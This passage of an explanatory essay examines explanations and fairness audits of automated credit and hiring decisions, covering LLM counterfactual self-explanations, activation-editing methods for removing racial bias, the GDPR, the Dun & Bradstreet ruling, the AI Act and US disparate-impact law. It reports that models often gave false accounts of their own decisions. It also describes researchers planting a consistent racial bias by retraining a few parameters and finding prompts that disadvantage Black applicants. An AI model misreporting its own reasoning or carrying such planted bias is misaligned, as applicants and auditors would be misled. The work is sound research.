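When o3 was free to make any change, all its answers reversed the prediction, but many were of little use. When asked what would have made a house expensive, it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four bathrooms, in 46% of cases. When it had to make the smallest change, only about 40% of its answers reversed the prediction. Across all seven models, requiring the smallest change reduced the share of correct answers on the income task from 97% to 36%. The models therefore mostly produced either weak counterfactuals far from the decision boundary or false statements about themselves.

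Larger models may do better on other tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short passages so that the models' own classifications would change. Each doubling of a model's size raised the share of successful edits by 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between success and general ability. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a few strong words can turn a bad review into a good one, while making a minimal change to a number requires the model to predict the threshold at which its own answer changes.

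Kalyvas and colleagues also had models identify the reasons for a classification before editing the text. The explanations then looked more reasonable, because the edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important, but they were less accurate, because the edits changed the classification less often.

Models' explanations of their own answers still contain some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's answers to related cases more accurately after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A firm that wants to give applicants counterfactuals written by a language model can fairly easily avoid sending false ones by first running each changed case through the system that made the decision.

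### Models that people can read

The most direct form of interpretability is a model simple enough to read in full. The bank that counts points has such a model, and anyone who sees its list of points can work out the decision about any applicant. Suppose the bank also deducts four points for living in certain postcodes. An applicant from one of them might learn from a counterfactual explanation only that she needed a higher income, but a reader of the list would see the deduction and could ask the bank to defend it.

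A readable model still needs an audit. Even if the hospital's model had been a short list of points for past admissions and diagnoses, it would still have underestimated Black patients' needs. Readers would not have known that the points predicted costs unless the developer had told them. They would also need population data to work out approval rates, as the example of the two towns showed. A list with hundreds of entries is also hardly easier to understand than the neural network it replaces.

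### Tracing and altering a network's computations

Large neural networks are too complex to read in this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for parts of the computation that correspond to recognisable concepts. As a network processes an application, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. If these numbers differ systematically between applications with Black names and those with white names, researchers can try to find and remove the difference.

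Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex. They first averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction $u$ in the space of possible activations. For each new applicant, they then changed the activations $v$ to

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u \rangle - b\big)\,u$$

The term $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far the applicant's activations lie along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If an applicant's activations lie at 7 and the midpoint is 4, the edit moves them back by 3. Every applicant's activations end up at 4, so the rest of the network can no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. The researchers made the same edit for sex, in every layer.

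In four open models, this edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction with other texts. However, it lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A counterfactual can show that a name mattered to a decision, but it provides no comparable way to stop the model from using the name.

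The same approach has had less success in medicine. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into many separate features. It found a feature that responded to words such as "African American" in hospital notes, but also to cocaine use and imprisonment. Artificially strengthening this feature raised the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in another. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race.

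Ahsan and Wallace then switched the feature off. This reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46% when they asked a model to invent patients who abused cocaine. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%. On more realistic tasks with patients' notes, switching the feature off did not reliably reduce bias. Internal changes can also overshoot. In *Fairness Pruning* (2026), the overall bias sometimes changed direction as researchers switched off more of the neurons that responded differently to different groups.

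Some models contain information about race that does not normally affect their decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The names made no difference to approval rates. But inside the main model they studied, the difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer. Amplifying this difference and adding it back at a sensitive layer could reverse nearly all the decisions. This intervention worked much better in one direction than in the other, and the more effective direction varied between models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also reports internal differences between groups in models that pass ordinary tests, and finds that altering these differences changed hiring rates.

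Tripathy and Buckmann found a weakness in the mortgage models that later changes could expose. They produced a consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's adjustable numbers, and they used another language model to find prompt wordings that put applicants with Black names at a disadvantage. This does not mean that the original models treated applicants unfairly. The matched applications showed no gap, and they are the better evidence of what happens to people as long as nobody alters the model. A lender that adapts a model would therefore have to test it again.

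They could not use sparse autoencoders to trace the difference to particular features, and other evidence suggests that current tools often find concepts without showing what role those concepts play. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some of these systems could use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but one of them identified the concept as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

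Karvonen and colleagues found the causes themselves by changing prompts. In one case, a model misdescribed the results of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They did not let the tools alter activations, because that could have come close to running the experiment that the systems were supposed to predict. The result therefore applies only to tools that read a model, but it suggests that changing the input and running the model again is often still the quickest way to learn why a language model behaved as it did.

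### What auditors often lack

Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital model's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later health. They call this a rare opportunity, because companies usually keep such models secret. Changing a network's activations also requires access to the network, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in commercial models but correct it only in open ones.

Lack of access to evidence about how a system behaves can decide legal disputes. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 cases about automated decisions from 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some of this evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. In one successful case, data on many applicants showed that a tutoring company's software had rejected people over 55, and the company settled for $365,000.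 Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so better access would not necessarily raise everyone's chances this much.

Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. The hospital had recorded how patients described their own race, but many companies have no such records. An auditor can guess people's race from their names, but errors make a gap look smaller. In town one, where the approval rates are 60% and 30%, assigning a random 20% of each group to the other would make the rates appear to be 54% and 36% and raise the impact ratio from 0.5 to 0.67.

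Matched applications avoid this problem because the auditor chooses the names, but they work only if the model recognises what the names are meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify each applicant's group from the full profile. The models recognised almost all of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A small gap for Native American applicants might therefore mean only that the model had not recognised them.

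Even with complete data, auditors have to choose a measure of fairness. Checking the hospital's model against costs would have shown almost no bias. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health instead, because the programme was supposed to help the people with the greatest medical needs. This is a good way to choose, since it ties the measure to a purpose the institution has already stated. It is harder to apply to a lender, whose purpose is to make a profit but who may have other obligations to applicants.

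### Using counterfactuals to follow up a gap

An audit can establish a gap without explaining it. In Keita and colleagues' study, salary estimates were higher for men, but the male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names and pronouns. The researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often write about them. The gap could have come from these descriptions or from the names and pronouns.

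To separate the effect of name, title and pronouns from that of gender-typical descriptions, the researchers changed one at a time in 300 résumés. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four acting as a senior recruiter. Typically male descriptions raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a reliable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An employer that removed only names from applications would therefore have left much of the gap in place.

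A bank's auditor could proceed similarly. Suppose an audit finds that the bank refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes and debts. The auditor could count how often each feature appears in each group's counterfactuals, as Goethals and colleagues do, and might identify postcode as a possible cause. The auditor could then give all the applicants in a new sample the same postcode, run the model again and measure how much of the gap disappears.

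Counterfactuals can suggest which features to test, but the statistical test needs the new sample because, with many features to choose from, some will differ between groups by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues took this precaution in their search for hidden influences. They used only 30 applications from each set to suggest features, then tested each suggestion on up to 2,500, requiring stronger evidence the more features they tried.

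Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kinds of data to predict different outcomes, because changing the inputs would not have revealed the fault in the hospital's model. They then compared the patients each model ranked highest. In the model trained to predict costs, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% in the model trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. This comparison is also a counterfactual, but it changes a decision the developers made instead of a fact about the patient.

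## What does the law require: an explanation, statistics, or both?

The lender in town one could give every refused applicant a true explanation and still approve group A twice as often as group B. In European and American law, some rules entitle an applicant to reasons for the decision about her, and separate rules concern how a firm's decisions affect groups, so a lender can follow one set and break the other.

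### The GDPR debate

Under the GDPR, a firm that makes automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this around the time the firm obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people request the same information later. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

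None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 does, but recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law and are not legally binding on their own.

Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a firm makes a decision, so it can only describe its system in general terms, such as in a website privacy notice. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and Wachter and colleagues inferred that it requires the same general description. They also cited guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, which then represented Europe's data protection regulators, under which a firm should provide information about the envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

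The guidelines were ambiguous enough that Barocas and colleagues reported the opposite, that the Working Party required at least explanations of specific decisions. But Wachter and colleagues read no provision as obliging a firm to explain its model's internal logic. They therefore offered counterfactuals as a way to meet and exceed the GDPR's requirements. They also wanted firms to provide counterfactuals when a human takes part in the decision, a case Article 22 does not cover.

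### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this debate. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good.

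An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, and another court later had to work out what the agency should disclose. That court's expert recommended giving CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

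The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. It reasoned mainly that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling contradicts Wachter and colleagues' view that no binding right exists, but supports their view that an explanation need not reveal the model's internal workings. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used.

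The judgment also comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. It suggests that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result.

One counterfactual may not always be enough, however. The Court left the finding to the Austrian judges, and that passage was about whether information is clear, not whether it is complete. At the bank that counts points, the counterfactual about income leaves out two of the three features used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, states that people must be able to understand both which of their data a firm used and how it used them. The bank would come much closer to meeting that requirement if it sent all three counterfactuals and explained that it awards points for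 each feature and lends to anyone with at least 35.

The judgment probably does not oblige the bank to justify its points. The Court relied on a passage in the Working Party's guidelines, where the Working Party asks firms to tell people "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. A bank could argue that naming its criteria is enough, even without evidence that people with steady jobs repay more often. In the same guidelines, the Working Party suggests that firms explain why they consider each category of data relevant, but only as an example of good information to give.

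An applicant who suspects an error in her records does not have to rely on the explanation, because Article 15 separately entitles her to see the data. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence that they consider good grounds for reversing a decision. The judgment clearly supports them on incorrect data. The right to give one's view also lets people submit facts that the model did not use. Their argument seems weakest for predictive multiplicity, because nothing in the judgment requires a bank to reveal what other equally good models would have decided.

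Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal one. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A firm that wants to keep information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted, which would have helped CK verify her own. The Court did not consider whether she could learn how often the agency rated women or ethnic minorities as not creditworthy, and the right it described does not include such statistics.

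### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring (*Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Someone significantly affected by such a decision can request an explanation from the organisation that used the system if she considers the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

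Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer made the final decision after looking at a score. According to BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation campaigned for Article 86 because people cannot challenge unfair or discriminatory decisions if they do not know why a firm decided against them.

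People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that summer, did not delay Article 86 but postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its scoring system does not legally count as high-risk.

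Some banks may avoid the duty for longer. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this means a bank that keeps its old model would be exempt from Article 86. The bank would still have to give applicants an explanation under the GDPR if its decisions were fully automated.

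The amendment has a more immediate effect on statistical testing. A bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity to calculate an impact ratio by ethnic group, but the GDPR treats ethnicity as sensitive data and restricts its use. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this exception to developers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use AI systems.

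They may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer have grounds to keep it, and prevent other parties from accessing it. Barring other parties could make it difficult to hire an independent auditor.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the extension permits firms to test for bias but doesn't require it. Developers of high-risk systems must look for bias and correct it, but for hiring and credit systems this duty starts only in December 2027. National bodies that enforce equality law can request the documentation that firms produce under the Act. A refused applicant in the EU can get an explanation but has no corresponding right to see that documentation, so the evidence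 about groups goes mostly to the authorities.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. According to Barocas and colleagues, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to name the principal reasons, usually no more than four. Acceptable reasons include "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, a stricter requirement than the definition of a counterfactual imposes. However, neither the law nor the regulation defines "principal" precisely.

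The official commentary suggests two ways to find the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, as shown by these invented averages for the bank that counts points.

| | Refused applicant | People who just qualified | All applicants |
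|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Size of loan | −20 | −17 | −20 |
| Total points | 20 | 36 | 40 |

The applicant loses the most points on her time in the job when compared with people who just qualified, but on her income when compared with everyone. A counterfactual uses the decision boundary to choose the reasons, but neither of these methods does. The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. It can write "length of employment" without telling her that hers was too short or that five years would have been enough.

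Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons work more like a justification, because they identify what counted most against the applicant, even if she could not easily change it. But these reasons still justify very little, because a lender that names income does not have to show that income predicts repayment.

### When the statistics themselves are the complaint

In town one, the lender could send every refused applicant an accurate notice citing her income and still face a claim of disparate impact. Under this American legal doctrine, a policy can be unlawful because of its effects on a group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court first accepted the doctrine in 1971, in an employment case.

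Someone bringing such a claim starts with statistics, such as the impact ratio of 0.5 in town one. The lender can reply that its policy serves a legitimate business need, perhaps by pointing out that 90% of its borrowers repay. The claimant can still win by showing that another policy would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. In town one, she might propose a rule that approves more of the 210 people in group B who would have repaid but whom the lender refused. The case starts with statistics and ends with an argument about the rationale for the lender's rule. Neither a counterfactual nor a credit notice supplies the evidence for either stage.

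The federal government has retreated from the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to exclude disparate-impact claims from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

These measures could not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can also bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. But the measures weakened federal enforcement and made it unclear whether people refused other kinds of loans could bring such claims. They did not change the duty to give principal reasons, so an American lender can face less pressure over its approval rates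 while still owing each refused applicant the same notice.

### Publishing impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to publish statistics about groups. An employer that relies substantially on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must then publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations matter because separate checks on each can miss discrimination, as with the Black woman who had five points.

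If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the best 5% of candidates, two groups could score above the median at the same rate and still have very different chances of an interview.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. That figure might help someone bring a discrimination claim under another law. Employers must also tell candidates in advance that they use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A rejected candidate can find out how the tool treats groups, but the law does not give her the reasons for her rejection, which is the reverse of CK's position.

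### Rights to evidence

Stewart argues that applicants need a right to evidence in addition to an explanation. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot tell whether the score is correct or test whether different information would have changed it. Even with evidence, she may have nowhere to appeal, the appeal may have no clear standards, or a successful appeal may change nothing. Stewart thinks regulation has focused on unexplained decisions and neglected these other obstacles.

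He proposes a right that he calls counterfactual interrogation. Like Huang and Grote, he would let applicants test changed versions of their own cases on the model, but he would make this a legal right that people can use before filing a lawsuit or hiring a lawyer. Access would depend on how much is at stake, and in high-risk areas licensed representatives would run the tests.

Stewart's evidence comes from the 168 legal cases in which people with access to evidence usually won and people without it almost always lost. He identified lack of access as the main obstacle in 126 of them. The way he classified the cases is a reason for caution, as is the question of which cases reach court. In borderline cases, he counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. People with specific claims probably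 had stronger cases anyway. Stewart also classified all the cases himself, although when he rechecked 50 of them two weeks later, he reached the same result on access for 47.

Evidence was also not always enough. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants obtained full access to the evidence but lost because of Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that access to evidence only gets a court to consider a person's claim.

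Counterfactual interrogation also would not have produced the statistics in the case of the tutoring company whose software rejected people over 55. A rejected 56-year-old applicant could have entered a lower age and seen the decision reverse, but only if the software used age itself rather than a proxy such as career length. Stewart presents his proposal as a complement to statistical audits, and this example shows why it could not replace them.

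### Costs, secrets and double standards

Firms can object that such rights would expose their models. At the bank that counts points, an applicant who can see her score needs only three questions, each changing one feature, to learn how many points each feature is worth. Limiting the number of questions would not protect a model this simple, though it would help with a complex one. The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment protects secrets better because only a regulator or a court has to see them, but the applicant depends on that authority to examine the model properly.

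Firms would have to build systems for testing decisions and pay staff to handle appeals. Stewart replies that firms would also benefit, because applicants would find errors that the firms had missed. That is plausible for a large lender but less so for a small one with few disputes. For applicants, the existing procedure can be very slow. More than five years after CK won her case in Austria, the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her about a contract worth €10 a month.

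Karlan and Kugelberg's objection about double standards is harder to answer, since a loan officer's hunch may be no easier to examine than a neural network. Stewart gives three reasons for treating algorithms differently: they repeat the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine them, and their scores allow exact tests. The second reason is the weakest, because few refused applicants ever question a loan officer under oath, and in a lawsuit they could question the people who built or chose the model.

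The law can avoid part of the double standard by applying the same duty to every decision-maker. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a model made the decision, and disparate-impact law also covers human decisions. A right to test decisions is harder to apply to human decision-makers. A bank can run its model again with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, but a loan officer who has already refused the applicant can only guess what she would have decided at the higher income.
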